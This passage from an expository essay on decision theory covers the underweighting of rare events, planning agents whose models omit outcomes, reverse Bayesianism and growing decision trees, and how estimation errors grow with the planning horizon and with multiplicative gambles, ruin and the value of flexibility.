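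| 32 with probability 2.5% | 3 with probability 25% | 64% | 12% |

In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if the students who sampled gave less weight to rare outcomes. For example, they were less worried by the 20% chance of getting nothing in the first problem, and less attracted by the small chance of 32 in the last. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second.

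The students pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with a 10% chance of 32, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. This happens because a small sample is generally more likely to contain too few rare outcomes than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, about 392 will see it less than the expected two times, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often.

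The outcomes the students saw influenced their choices. When the rare outcome was good, students who saw it less often than expected chose the gamble with that outcome 23% of the time, while the others chose it 58% of the time. When the rare outcome was bad, the figures were 92% and 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether these unrepresentative samples explain the whole effect. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that they do, according to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). If so, people may use their samples sensibly and just have drawn unlucky ones. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error alone would explain.

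Sampling error does not seem to explain all of the 2004 results. The average of the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, while the average of the first half predicted only 59%. Students therefore gave more weight to recent outcomes, and a rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few. In the problem where one gamble had a 2.5% chance of paying 32, six students saw the 32 at least as often as its probability implied. Their sample average for that gamble was at least 0.8, and a single 32 in ten draws would make it 3.2. The other gamble was worth 0.75 on average, but only two of the six chose the one with the 32. Six students are too few to be conclusive, but they do not seem to have simply compared averages.

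### Reconciling the two biases

These findings are compatible with utility-weighted sampling if the two biases arise at different stages. A person who learns from experience cannot choose which outcomes occur, and a rare outcome usually does not occur in a short series. Extremity matters later, when the person recalls what happened. In the theory of Lieder and colleagues, more extreme experiences leave stronger memories, but an outcome that never occurred leaves no memory.

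Suppose many people have each tried the risky option 20 times and survived any disasters. About 82% of them have never experienced the disaster and will tend to ignore it. If memory strength is proportional to the size of the gain or loss, then for someone who has experienced the disaster once, it has a strength of 1000 and the 19 good outcomes have a combined strength of 19 × 12 = 228. The disaster comes to mind first 81% of the time, although it makes up only 5% of this person's experience. Most people therefore underweight the disaster, while a minority greatly overweight it.

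Someone who reads a description of a gamble has the rare outcome in mind from the start, even if they have never experienced it. This would explain why the students who read about the gambles gave rare outcomes more weight. Madan's participants chose hundreds of times between doors whose extreme outcomes occurred half the time, so they had plenty of extreme outcomes to remember.

The explanation does not fit all the results. The six students who had seen the 32 often enough should have been strongly attracted to it, but most were not. The simple version of the theory also assumes that people forget nothing, whereas the students gave extra weight to recent draws.

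Hertwig and colleagues think the difference between reading about a risk and learning about it from experience may help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccination. Parents who look up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, and can easily imagine it happening to their own child. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen it happen.

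## Branches the agent has not thought of

A doctor who has never seen a seizure after vaccination can still read that such seizures happen. An agent is worse off if its model gives a disaster zero probability or doesn't include it. More sampling does not help in either case, because it can only produce outcomes with nonzero probability in the model.

### When the simulator gives a branch zero probability

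Suppose the agent's simulator for the risky option leaves out the disaster. Every draw is then 12, so even after a billion draws the average is 12, which is 10.12 too high, and the estimated standard deviation is zero. Importance sampling doesn't help, because even if the agent forces the disaster into its sample, it multiplies that draw by *p*/*q*, and its model sets *p* to zero.

An agent can easily assign zero probability to a possible future by accident. For example, a bank that simulates next year by resampling days from the past twenty years can never generate a one-day loss larger than the largest in those twenty years.

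*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that experience may not expose the mistake. The paper studies agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Its proof uses a very small problem, which can be described as a search for gold. The agent can dig at one of three sites, and finding gold is worth 100. Site A has no gold, site B has some with probability *p*, and site C certainly has some. The agent's model wrongly implies that every site is empty. Its planner considers only A and B, simulates *N* digs at each, and picks the site with the higher average payoff, or A if they tie.

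All 2*N* simulated digs find nothing, whatever the value of *p*, so the agent always digs at A. With a correct model, it would choose B if at least one of the *N* simulated digs there succeeded, which has probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.2 and *N* is 10, the chance that at least one sample includes the branch is 89%. With the wrong model, that chance is zero for every *N*. Site C is the best of the three, but the planner considers only the other two, of which B is better.

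The theorem concerns how much of the loss is due to the model. The agent gets nothing when it could have had 100. The model's share of that loss is what a correct model would have earned the agent on average, which is 100 × *p* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]. The rest is due to the planner, which never considers C. With ten simulated digs per site, the model accounts for about 18 of the 100 if *p* is 0.2, and about 90 if *p* is 0.9. The agent has the same experience in both cases, because it digs at A and finds nothing, as its model predicted.

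Zhu and colleagues prove that no method of dividing the blame can guarantee an expected error below 50 in every such world, so none has a better guarantee than always answering "half each". This holds however many times the agent digs at A, even if the investigator can inspect the model and every simulated dig.

The agent can still discover the error by digging at B. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in the result of an action the agent had not tried. Attributions based on the agent's experience alone were right 50.25% of the time, about chance, and targeted trials raised this to 100%.

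They also calculate how many trials are enough. Suppose a world has *D* states and *m* combinations of a state and an action. To be confident, except with probability α, that no set of successors has its probability wrong by more than *a*, the agent needs about

(*D* ln 2 + ln(4*m*/α)) / (2*a*²)

real trials of each combination. With three states, three actions and both α and *a* at 0.05, that is 1,732 trials of each of the nine combinations. The formula contains *D*, so the agent must be able to list the states before it starts. It can then correct a listed state's probability from zero, but the guarantee doesn't cover a state that is missing from the list.

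*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) distinguishes giving an event zero probability from being unaware of it. Someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it will not happen and would bet everything they own against it. Someone who is unaware of the event has not thought about its absence either, so they have no view on the bet, just as a sailor who has never heard of the Sirens has no view on whether they exist.

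### Keeping the old ratios

When an agent thinks of a new possibility, it has to assign it a probability. Bayes' rule cannot supply one, because it only removes possibilities and rescales those that remain. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for adding possibilities. The agent takes probability from all the old possibilities, in proportion to their probabilities, and gives it to the new ones, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

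In this theory, a state of the world specifies what every available act would lead to. For example, a sailor can sail home directly or make a detour, and he thinks he will arrive either early or late. Two acts with two possible consequences each give 2² = 4 states. He is sure the detour would make him late, so only two states have positive probability. The direct route gets him home early in one, which has probability 0.8, and late in the other, which has probability 0.2.

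He then hears that ships on the direct route are sometimes lost with all hands. With three consequences there are 3² = 9 states, and he gives only three of them positive probability. If he gives death on the direct route a probability of 10%, reverse Bayesianism requires him to keep the ratio of early to late arrival at four to one, so their probabilities become 72% and 18%. If he later learns that no ship was ever lost, updating by Bayes' rule returns them to 80% and 20%.

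A new act changes the states differently, by dividing each old state according to what the act would do. If the sailor learns that he could stop his ears with wax, the state in which the direct route kills him becomes two, one in which wax would save him and one in which it would not. Together they keep the old state's probability, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

The main argument for the rule concerns bets. Suppose the sailor would rather bet on arriving early than on arriving late. If both bets are void when the ship is lost, they differ only in cases he had already considered, so the news about lost ships gives him no reason to change his preference. If this holds for bets of every size, the ratio between the probabilities of arriving early and arriving late must stay the same. Karni and Vierø also assume that discoveries do not change attitudes to risk.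 Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested this assumption in 2017 and could not reject it, although their participants learned only of extra prizes in lotteries.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because it does not determine how likely the new possibility is. Suppose early arrival is worth 10, late arrival 6 and death −1000. Before the news, the direct route was worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, compared with 6 for the detour. If death has probability *q*, the direct route is worth 9.2(1 − *q*) − 1000*q*, so the detour is better if *q* is above about 0.317%. The decision therefore depends on *q*, which the theory leaves open. Karni and Vierø reply, correctly, that ordinary Bayesian theory does not say what an agent's initial probabilities should be either, but this does not help the sailor choose a route.

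Schipper's deeper objection is that the agent formed its old probabilities using an incomplete list of possibilities, so it is not clear why it should trust their ratios. For example, a detective investigating a theft suspects a burglar and the butler equally until she finds a broken window. She thinks the window would be broken with probability 0.9 if a burglar did it and 0.3 if the butler did, so she now thinks the burglar is three times as likely as the butler. Then it occurs to her that last night's storm could also have broken the window, with probability 0.5. The chance of finding it broken is now 0.95 with a burglar and 0.65 with the butler, so the ratio should fall from 3 to about 1.5.

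A defender of the rule could say that the detective has also reassessed her evidence, and that the rule was never meant to cover such reassessments. But new ideas often lead people to reassess their evidence, so the rule is safest when the new possibility doesn't affect the evidence for the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson also present exceptions to the rule. Hammond takes these to show the limits of theories in which a tree can only gain branches or be cut short and every branch has a positive probability. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

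Schipper shows that even a little doubt about the old probabilities can make an agent appear to break the rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a set of probabilities that makes rain and no rain equally likely, and 10% confident in another that makes rain twice as likely as no rain. It acts on the set it trusts most. It then becomes aware of something that splits both possibilities. If there are ten equally credible ways to extend the first set but only one way to extend the second, each extension of the first gets 9%, while the extension of the second keeps the full 10% and becomes the most trusted. The agent's odds on rain go from 1:1 to 2:1, although it has learned nothing about the weather. The shift occurs because the agent acts on one set and ignores the others. An agent that averaged over all of them would put rain at 51.7% both before and after.

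### A branch labelled "something else"

The agent can reserve some probability in advance for everything it has not thought of by adding a branch with no description, called a catch-all. In an example of Schipper's, someone drawing balls from an urn expects red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. After drawing a green ball, they can keep the probabilities of red and blue and split the 1/4 for new colours between green and colours not yet seen.

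If the agent has a record of real outcomes, it can use the Good-Turing estimate as a guide to the catch-all's probability. The catch-all's utility is harder to find. Suppose an option's known outcomes average 12, its catch-all has probability 1%, and the alternative is worth 5. The option is worth 11.88 plus 1% of the catch-all's utility, so it is the better choice if that utility is above −688. The agent could estimate the damage from a named danger, such as a fire, but it has no basis for estimating the utility of an outcome it hasn't thought of, which might as easily be a large gain as a large loss.

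The catch-all can also differ between options. A new drug and an old one both have effects that nobody has thought of, but doctors have had decades to notice the old drug's effects. An agent that gives both catch-alls the same probability and utility treats the drugs as equally well understood. If it gives them different values, it needs a reason for the size of the difference.

In Karni and Vierø's (2016) theory, an agent's choices reveal how likely it thinks it is to discover unknown consequences and what utility it assigns to them, even though it cannot imagine these consequences and they may not exist. The theory shows that an agent can treat the unknown consistently. But because the utility is inferred from the agent's choices, an agent that is still deciding cannot use the theory to work out what to choose.

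De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* argues that orthodox Bayesian theory handles new possibilities well. Some philosophers think the theory needs changing, on the grounds that a proposition with no content of its own is too defective to have a probability. In de Canson's view, becoming aware of something means learning to tell apart possibilities that one previously lumped together. The early sailors' branch "sail close" would then already have covered both a safe passage and death on the island. Its probability could therefore have been right, but the sailors' utility for it was still wrong because they had valued the whole branch as a safe passage.

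### Trees that grow

Hammond rejects the idea that the agent can start from a set of states large enough to hold everything it might later think of, since only an all-knowing analyst could list them all. Instead, he lets the decision tree grow in ways that no single model contains, and calls a tree that has grown "enlivened".

A tree can grow at its end, when an apparent final outcome turns out to lead to further choices or events. It can also grow in the middle of a branch, when something unforeseen might happen there. The agent then either continues as planned or is diverted into a new part of the tree. The new parts can also grow in these ways.

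Circe's advice takes Odysseus through several such steps. The table uses the sailor's utilities from above, assumes that a ship that escapes the Sirens arrives early, and assigns a utility of 15 to arriving early after hearing them sing. The detour has a utility of 6 throughout.

| What the tree now includes | Value of sailing close | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only early and late arrival | 10 | Sail close |
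| The Sirens, whose song makes sailors stay and die | −1000 | Detour |
| Wax for everyone's ears | 10 | Sail close with wax |
| Odysseus tied to the mast with his ears open | 15 | Sail close, tied to the mast |

In the second tree, the sailors could in principle hear the song and sail on, which would be worth 10. But the song changes what they want, and no earlier sailor had managed to leave. The value of sailing close therefore has to be based on the choice they would make after hearing the song, not the one they would prefer beforehand.

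As the tree becomes more complete, the estimated value of sailing close falls by 1,010 and then rises by the same amount. An agent that has just discovered one danger therefore cannot assume that its estimate is now nearly right.

Like Dearden and Boutilier's robot, Hammond's agent plans again after each decision, but it uses the effort this saves to enrich the remaining tree. Its leaf values, which Hammond calls subjective evaluations, allow for growth that the agent cannot yet describe. They should also cover anything that no branch represents.

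He considers an agent that knows its model may need revising but can say only a little about how. Growth that the agent has fully modelled is just part of an ordinary tree, and there is nothing useful to say about growth it does not suspect at all, as with the early sailors.

A subjective evaluation combines the probability of a surprise and how good or bad it would be into a single number, whereas a catch-all keeps them separate. The agent doesn't have to imagine the surprise to give it a utility, and it can use different evaluations for different options. But a single number is harder to criticize. If an agent values a position at 7, nobody can tell whether it expects frequent small surprises or rare terrible ones.

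### Whether the evaluation can be more than a guess

Hammond suggests improving these evaluations with Monte Carlo tree search or scenario planning. Tree search only improves estimates of branches already in the model, as the simulated digs for gold showed. Scenario planning can reveal missing branches because people sometimes think of something new when they work through a future in detail, though this depends on who takes part.

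Checking the same model repeatedly can also strengthen a mistake. Hammond describes a game in which the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik, playing the computer program Deep Fritz, made a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next move. Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated the line again and again since his 29th move, five moves earlier. Hammond attributes the mistake to Kramnik becoming fixed on his plan and failing to revise his picture of the game. In chess, a fresh look at the board is enough to find the missing branch because the rules determine every legal move, but the sailors had no such rules to consult.

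An evaluation can be more than a guess when the agent has records of many similar decisions. Suppose a builder finds that 40 past contracts earned 15 less on average than he estimated when he signed them. Taking 15 off his next estimate allows for strikes, buried pipes and everything else he failed to list, without describing any of it. Part of the shortfall will be due to the optimizer's curse, which the correction also covers. But the correction is an average, so it may not suit a contract unlike those 40.

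### Preparing for surprises

The builder's correction is a reserve, an amount the agent subtracts from an option's estimated value to allow for surprises. A reserve is easy to apply, but it often leaves the decision unchanged. If the sailor subtracts 3 from both of his routes, the direct one still has the higher value, 6.2 to 3. To change his decision, he would have to subtract more than 3.2 from the direct route alone, and he needs a reason to treat that route differently.

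An agent's experience may give him reason to expect branches he has not thought of. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that new awareness always comes as a surprise, yet people seem to learn which situations are likely to produce it. A captain who could not say what might happen in uncharted waters may still know that more goes wrong there than on a route he sails every week. Grant and Quiggin, in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, reach a similar view from logic. On the standard logical account of belief, nobody can believe that there are propositions they are unaware of, but a person can infer that there probably are some from their own past surprises and from seeing how much other people miss.

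Past surprises are a poor guide to rare disasters. If 50 ships have taken the direct route and all have arrived, the sailor can rule out only a loss rate above 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The detour is better if the loss rate is above about 0.317%, and ruling that out would take 944 safe voyages. The record may also be biased. Captains who met the Sirens never came home to report them, so a rate based on returning captains' reports would be zero. Comparing the number of ships that left port with the number that arrived would be better, because it would show how many were lost even if nobody knew why.

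Another response is to prefer options that the agent can reverse. In Hammond's example, a village considering a deeper well realizes only after its first analysis that deepening it might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Suppose deepening the well looks worth 10, waiting a year loses 1, and there is a probability *m* that the village learns something during the year that makes the deeper well worth −*L*. If the village has waited, it can then cancel the project, so waiting is better if *mL* is more than 1. If *m* is 5%, waiting is better when *L* is more than 20. The village doesn't have to know what it would discover, but it does need some idea of how likely and how serious the discovery is.

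Hammond thinks his approach may help to justify the precautionary principle. In the European Commission's version, which he quotes, an action that might harm the public or the environment should not go ahead while scientists disagree about the risk, although the decision can be reviewed when more is known. He traces the reasoning to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who pointed out that a society that has invested too little can invest more later, but may be unable to undo investing too much. The estimated benefit of an irreversible act should therefore be reduced to reflect the options it removes. Hammond adds that the analysis of such an act has probably missed some of its consequences, and he regards the principle as one of many ways to allow for them. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, likewise interpret it as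 a rule of thumb for people who may face unpleasant surprises.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle gives governments no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. The village that leaves its well alone may run out of water in a drought, which can also have unforeseen consequences. The argument for waiting therefore works only if surprises are more likely, or worse, when the village acts than when it waits. That is plausible when the choice is between a new technology and a familiar one, but much less so when the present situation is changing fast.

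Waiting helps only if the agent learns about the missing branches in the meantime. The sailors could have stayed in harbour for a year without learning about the Sirens, unless someone like Circe came to tell them. An agent also judges whether an act is reversible from its own tree of possible futures. The sailors' tree left out the Sirens, so they thought they could turn back at any point on the direct route.

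A small trial can reveal outcomes that nobody had listed, and it limits the loss if they are bad. The village could deepen one well a little and measure the water in its neighbours' wells for a season. The trial would miss harm that takes longer than a season to appear or that begins only when every village has a deep well.

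## How the errors grow with the length of the horizon

A one-season trial of a deeper well misses harm that takes years to appear. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead has the same problem, and it often can't plan further because the work of searching grows exponentially with depth. The resulting errors usually grow with the length of the future that matters, and they can make an option look either too good or too bad.

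### Early payoffs

Suppose an agent that does not discount the future can have either 10 now or 1 per period for 50 periods, starting now. The series is worth 50. If the agent looks 8 periods ahead and assigns zero value to anything later, it values the series at 8, an error of 42, and takes the 10. It would also value a series of 500 payments at 8, an error of 492.

A short horizon also hides late costs. An action that pays 10 now and costs 1 in each of the next 50 periods is worth −40, but this agent values it at 2 because it counts only the first 8 costs. In the horizon effect, a chess program finds moves that push a loss beyond its search depth. This agent goes wrong even without such moves, because most of the payoffs come after its horizon.

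How far ahead the agent needs to look depends on its discount factor. Aslanides and colleagues measure this distance by the effective horizon, the number of steps that cover a chosen share of the total discounted reward when the average reward is the same at every step. To cover 95%, an agent needs 29 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, 299 with 0.99 and 2,995 with 0.999.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the 50 payments are worth only 9.95, so taking the 10 is correct. Lowering the discount factor until the search is feasible makes a short horizon harmless only by changing what the agent is trying to maximize.

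### Discounting that comes from noise

A perfectly patient agent can also appear to discount the future if it estimates distant events less accurately than near ones. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show how in the working paper *Myopia and Discounting*. Their agent wants to know the utility *u* of an event *t* periods away. From experience of similar events, it believes that *u* has mean μ and variance σ_u². It also simulates the event and gets a signal *s*, which equals *u* plus random noise. The noise has mean zero and variance σ_ε² × *t*, as it would if each simulated period added an independent error with variance σ_ε².

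If everything is normally distributed, the agent should shrink the signal towards μ, as Smith and Winkler recommend against the optimizer's curse. Their formula gives the signal a weight of

*D*(*t*) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²*t*) = 1/(1 + α*t*), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u²,

and the agent's estimate is μ + *D*(*t*) × (*s* − μ).

When μ is zero, the average estimate for an event worth *u* is *D*(*t*) × *u*, so to an observer the agent seems to discount future utility. With α = 0.1, an event worth 10 gets an average estimate of 5 if it is 10 periods away and 1 if it is 90 periods away. The implied discount rate, α/(1 + α*t*), is 10% a period at the start, 5% after 10 periods and 1% after 90. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. A constant discount rate would require the variance of the noise to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption. It is more plausible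 for a simulator whose errors multiply at every step.

Because the rate falls with delay, the agent's preferences can reverse as time passes. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes ten periods later. When the earlier reward is 20 periods away, the average estimates are 3.3 and 3.75, so the agent tends to prefer the later reward. When the earlier reward is available at once, the estimates are 10 and 7.5, so it tends to prefer the earlier one. People who know they will give in to temptation may want to bind themselves in advance, but Gabaix and Laibson's agent does not, because its later estimates are more accurate than its earlier ones.

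Noise pulls estimates towards μ, which can raise them as well as lower them. If μ is 1 and α is 0.1, an event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, and a loss of 1 looks like a gain when it is more than 10 periods away. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole. She would lose 4 by hitting it and 2 by swerving now. The average loss from hitting a pothole is 1, with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 9. Her average estimate of the loss from hitting this one is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, which is less than the loss from swerving, so she usually drives on and loses 4.

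Her decision was reasonable given what she could see. Her estimates are correct on average across all potholes, because she overrates the mild ones and underrates the bad ones, so raising every distant estimate would make her decisions worse. She needs a more accurate simulation, and one way to get it is to average *n* independent simulations, which divides α by *n*. With α at 0.1, averaging ten simulations raises the average estimate for an event worth 10 that is 10 periods away from 5 to 9.1.

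### Tests of the noise explanation

Gabaix and Laibson cite a 2015 study by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden that fits this account. Monkeys doing an abstract task on a screen chose as if they discounted rewards by 10% a second. In a similar task that resembled foraging, which monkeys presumably simulate better, they discounted very little.

*Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) extends the model by assuming that people simulate an event more carefully when more is at stake. The extended model predicts that people discount large rewards less than small ones and choose more consistently when the rewards are large. In data from 1,284 people who made the same 27 choices, it did decisively better than the standard alternatives. In a new experiment with 221 people, however, a conventional hyperbolic formula fitted best. That formula let both discounting and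 consistency vary with the size of the reward, but did not derive either from noise.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, removed the delay from the task. They replaced $50 in 12 months with $50 that shrank by 4% twelve times and was payable immediately, making it worth about $31. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, the same hyperbolic pattern as with real delays. Among 500 people who did both tasks, the correlation between behaviour in the two was 0.34.

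This suggests that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation. The result supports Gabaix and Laibson's account only in part, because a shrinking payment involves no future event to simulate. Enke and colleagues also found that people who were confident in their choices still discounted real delays, at a nearly constant rate. Noise may therefore be a better explanation for why the measured discount rate falls with delay than for why people discount at all.

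### Errors in the model

The agent's simulator can also be wrong about how the world changes. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it gets a whole 10-step path right about 90% of the time, but a 100-step path only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To get 90% of the 100-step paths right, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

In the worst case, one wrong step makes every later reward wrong as well. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and each reward is between 0 and 1, the estimated total can be off by up to 0.53 over 10 steps and 37 over 100. The maximum error grows about 70-fold when the horizon grows tenfold, because a longer path has more chances for a mistake and more rewards after it. The direction of the error depends on what the model gets wrong. For example, the estimated value of a machine will be too high if the model leaves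 out breakdowns and too low if it leaves out repairs. When the agent compares many plans, it also tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates.

Errors partly cancel if they are independent, average zero and add up rather than compound. Suppose a firm predicts the change in its sales each month with a typical error of 1, as often too high as too low. Its forecast of the level of sales after 100 months has a typical error of only 10, because the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of months. If every prediction is instead 1 too high, the errors don't cancel and the forecast is 100 too high.

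In some systems, earlier errors also shrink on their own. *Random-Sampling Monte-Carlo Tree Search Methods for Cost Approximation in Long-Horizon Optimal Control* (Ragi and Mittelmann, 2020) uses a simplified oven as an example. The oven's next temperature is (1 − *a*) times the present one, plus *a* times the control setting, plus a random disturbance. With *a* = 0.1, an error of one degree in the present temperature shrinks to 0.35 degrees after 10 steps. In a system that multiplied errors by 1.1 at each step, the same error would grow to 2.6 degrees after 10 steps and to nearly 14,000 after 100.

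Ragi and Mittelmann use the oven to test a common shortcut, which is to simulate one path on which every disturbance takes its average value. The cost to minimize includes *r* times the squared distance between the final temperature and a target. Real disturbances push the temperature off target in both directions, and a miss on either side adds to the cost. A single average path therefore always understates the expected cost, by

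*r*σ² × [1 + (1 − *a*)² + … + (1 − *a*)^(2(*H* − 1))],

where σ² is the variance of a disturbance and *H* the horizon. With *r* = 10, σ = 1 and *a* = 0.1, the shortfall is 10 for one step, 46 for ten and 53 for a hundred. The control settings do not appear in this formula, so the error is the same for every plan and cannot change which one looks best. It would matter if the agent were comparing the oven with another way of doing the job.

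An agent can also correct errors by replanning as it goes. Suppose a navigator's model omits a current that pushes the ship one kilometre sideways every hour. With no corrections, the ship is 100 kilometres off course after 100 hours. If the navigator checks the ship's position every five hours and steers back, the ship never gets much more than five kilometres off course, even though the model still omits the current.

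Replanning works here because the navigator can observe the error and reverse its effects, and because even a faulty model is good enough to choose the next heading. It helps much less when the first choice is irreversible. If the current makes one of two routes too slow and the ship cannot turn back, a navigator who has taken that route will discover the problem too late to switch.

### When growth multiplies

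Long-run estimates are especially difficult when gains and losses multiply. For example, an agent might keep its whole stake in a gamble that, each round, raises the stake by 50% or cuts it by 40% with equal chances. The stake grows by 5% a round on average, so its mean after 100 rounds is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times the starting stake. But a gain and a loss together multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The median path has 50 of each, so it ends at 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the starting stake.

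| Rounds | Mean | Median | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 0.072 | 24% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 200 | 17,300 | 0.00003 | 5% |

After 100 rounds, over half of the mean comes from paths with 71 or more gains. The probability of such a path is about 1.6 in 100,000, so an agent would need about 62,000 rollouts to expect one. With 1,000 rollouts, there is a 65% chance that no path has more than 66 gains, and the average estimate in those cases is about 18, compared with the true mean of 131. A typical small sample therefore understates the mean, but the sample average is still unbiased because a few samples contain an extremely successful path and give estimates far above 131.

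Importance sampling can remove this error. If the agent simulates gains with probability 5/7 instead of 1/2, each simulated gain gets a weight of 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7 and each loss a weight of 0.5/(2/7) = 1.75. The weighted gain is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, and the weighted loss is 1.75 × 0.6 = 1.05. Every weighted path then gives exactly 1.05¹⁰⁰, so one rollout is enough. In a more complicated problem, the agent could not find the ideal probabilities, but rough approximations can still save many rollouts.

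People disagree about whether an agent should act on the mean, even when the agent knows it. Part of the disagreement is about what the numbers measure. If they are amounts of money, expected utility theory does not require the agent to maximize their mean, because an extra pound may be worth less to someone who already has many. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, each round changes that utility by (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 = −0.05 on average, so the agent refuses the gamble however many rounds are offered. But if the numbers are already utilities, for example because they count lives saved and every life matters equally, 100 rounds are worth 131 times the starting stake under the theory.

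Critics argue against using the mean because an agent lives through only one path, and its chance of ending ahead approaches zero as the rounds continue. A defender can answer that a high chance of doing better is not enough to make an option good. The risky option from the first section beats the safe one 99 times in 100, but its expected utility is lower because of the remaining case. Anyone who rejects it for that reason must also, to be consistent, count a rare and enormous gain in full.

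The mean is easier to defend for someone who cares about the total over many independent paths, but the number of paths has to be very large. If a thousand people each take the gamble for 100 rounds, their average result has the same distribution as the average over a thousand rollouts, so it will probably be far below 131.

The rules also lead to different stakes. An agent that maximizes the mean stakes all its wealth each round. An agent with logarithmic utility stakes a quarter of its wealth, which gives the highest long-run growth rate. After 100 rounds, the second agent's mean wealth is only 3.5 times its starting wealth, but its median is 1.9 times, compared with 0.005 times for the first agent.

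### Ruin

In the gamble, an agent can in principle recover from any loss, whereas ruin is a loss that ends the series. A 1% risk of ruin in each period becomes a 9.6% risk over 10 periods, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. A search that looks only a few periods ahead therefore underestimates the danger of a repeated risk.

This can lead an agent to reject worthwhile precautions. Suppose a business faces a 1% risk of ruin in each period and earns 1 in every period it survives. A precaution would halve the risk but cost 5% of income. Over 8 periods, the business expects to earn 7.65 without the precaution and 7.43 with it. Over 100 periods, it expects to earn 62.8 without it and 74.5 with it.

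Sampling only the likeliest paths understates the risk of ruin even more. To keep the number of paths manageable, Ragi and Mittelmann retain only the most probable ones at each step. For the business without the precaution, the likeliest path over 100 periods is the one on which it always survives, which has a probability of 37%. The risk of ruin is spread over 100 paths, one for each period in which ruin can come, and each has a probability of at most 1%. If the agent keeps the ten likeliest paths and rescales their probabilities, it estimates the risk of ruin at 19% instead of 63%.

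Uncertainty about the size of the risk has the opposite effect. Suppose the risk is either zero or 2% in every period, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 1%, but the chance of ruin over 100 periods is half of 87%, or 43%. An agent that simulates this business should draw the risk once for each rollout. If it draws the risk again at every step, it will estimate 63%, because it treats a fixed risk as if it changed every period.

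If the business survives 100 periods, the chance that it faces no risk rises from 50% to 88%, and the average risk in the next period falls from 1% to 0.23%. A risk of ruin reduces the value of later rewards, as a discount rate does, so this agent's discount rate falls with time. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) derives hyperbolic discounting in a similar way, by adding uncertainty about the rate to an exponential model. People whose choices look inconsistent under a fixed rate may therefore just be unsure what the rate is.

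### The value of keeping options open

An agent that examines only one future sees no reason to keep its options open, because in that future it knows which option it will want. Suppose someone booking a restaurant for next week has a 60% chance of wanting fish and a 40% chance of wanting steak. The dish they want is worth 10 to them, and the other is worth 4. The fish restaurant is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, the steak restaurant is worth 6.4, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. If they consider only the most likely future, the fish restaurant and the one that serves both each seem to be worth 10, so they will choose the fish restaurant if the other costs even slightly more.

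Drawing more futures quickly corrects this error, as long as the agent does not plan for each one separately as if it knew that future would happen. The taste is the same across two random futures 52% of the time, but across five only 9% of the time.

Economists have studied this kind of preference since the 1960s. *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962) was an early attempt to express it formally. According to the conference volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans's idea covered uncertainty about both which goods people will want and when they will want them.

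Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent that chooses a set of options now and picks one of them later. The agent has a preference for flexibility if it never ranks a set below any part of that set. It may also rank two sets combined strictly above each one alone, as in the restaurant example. Kreps shows that uncertainty about future tastes can explain such choices. To value a set, the agent finds the best option in it for each possible taste, then adds up the values of those options. In this order, the restaurant with both dishes is worth 10, while an agent that fixed one dish in advance would get at most 7.6.

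The value of an open choice often grows with the time before the agent has to decide. Suppose two uses of a building are equally good today, and the difference between their values changes each year by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. After *t* years, the difference has a standard deviation of √*t*. The right to choose the better use then is worth about 0.4 × √*t* more than committing to one now, which is 0.4 after one year and 4 after a hundred. If the agent considers only a single average path, this right appears worthless at any horizon, because the two uses stay equally good on that path. A noisy search can instead overvalue open options, as explained in the section on the optimizer's curse.

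Hammond's account of leaf values draws on Koopmans and Kreps. A leaf value takes later choices into account, so if today's best plan does equally well from two positions but only one of them allows a change of plan, that position is worth more.

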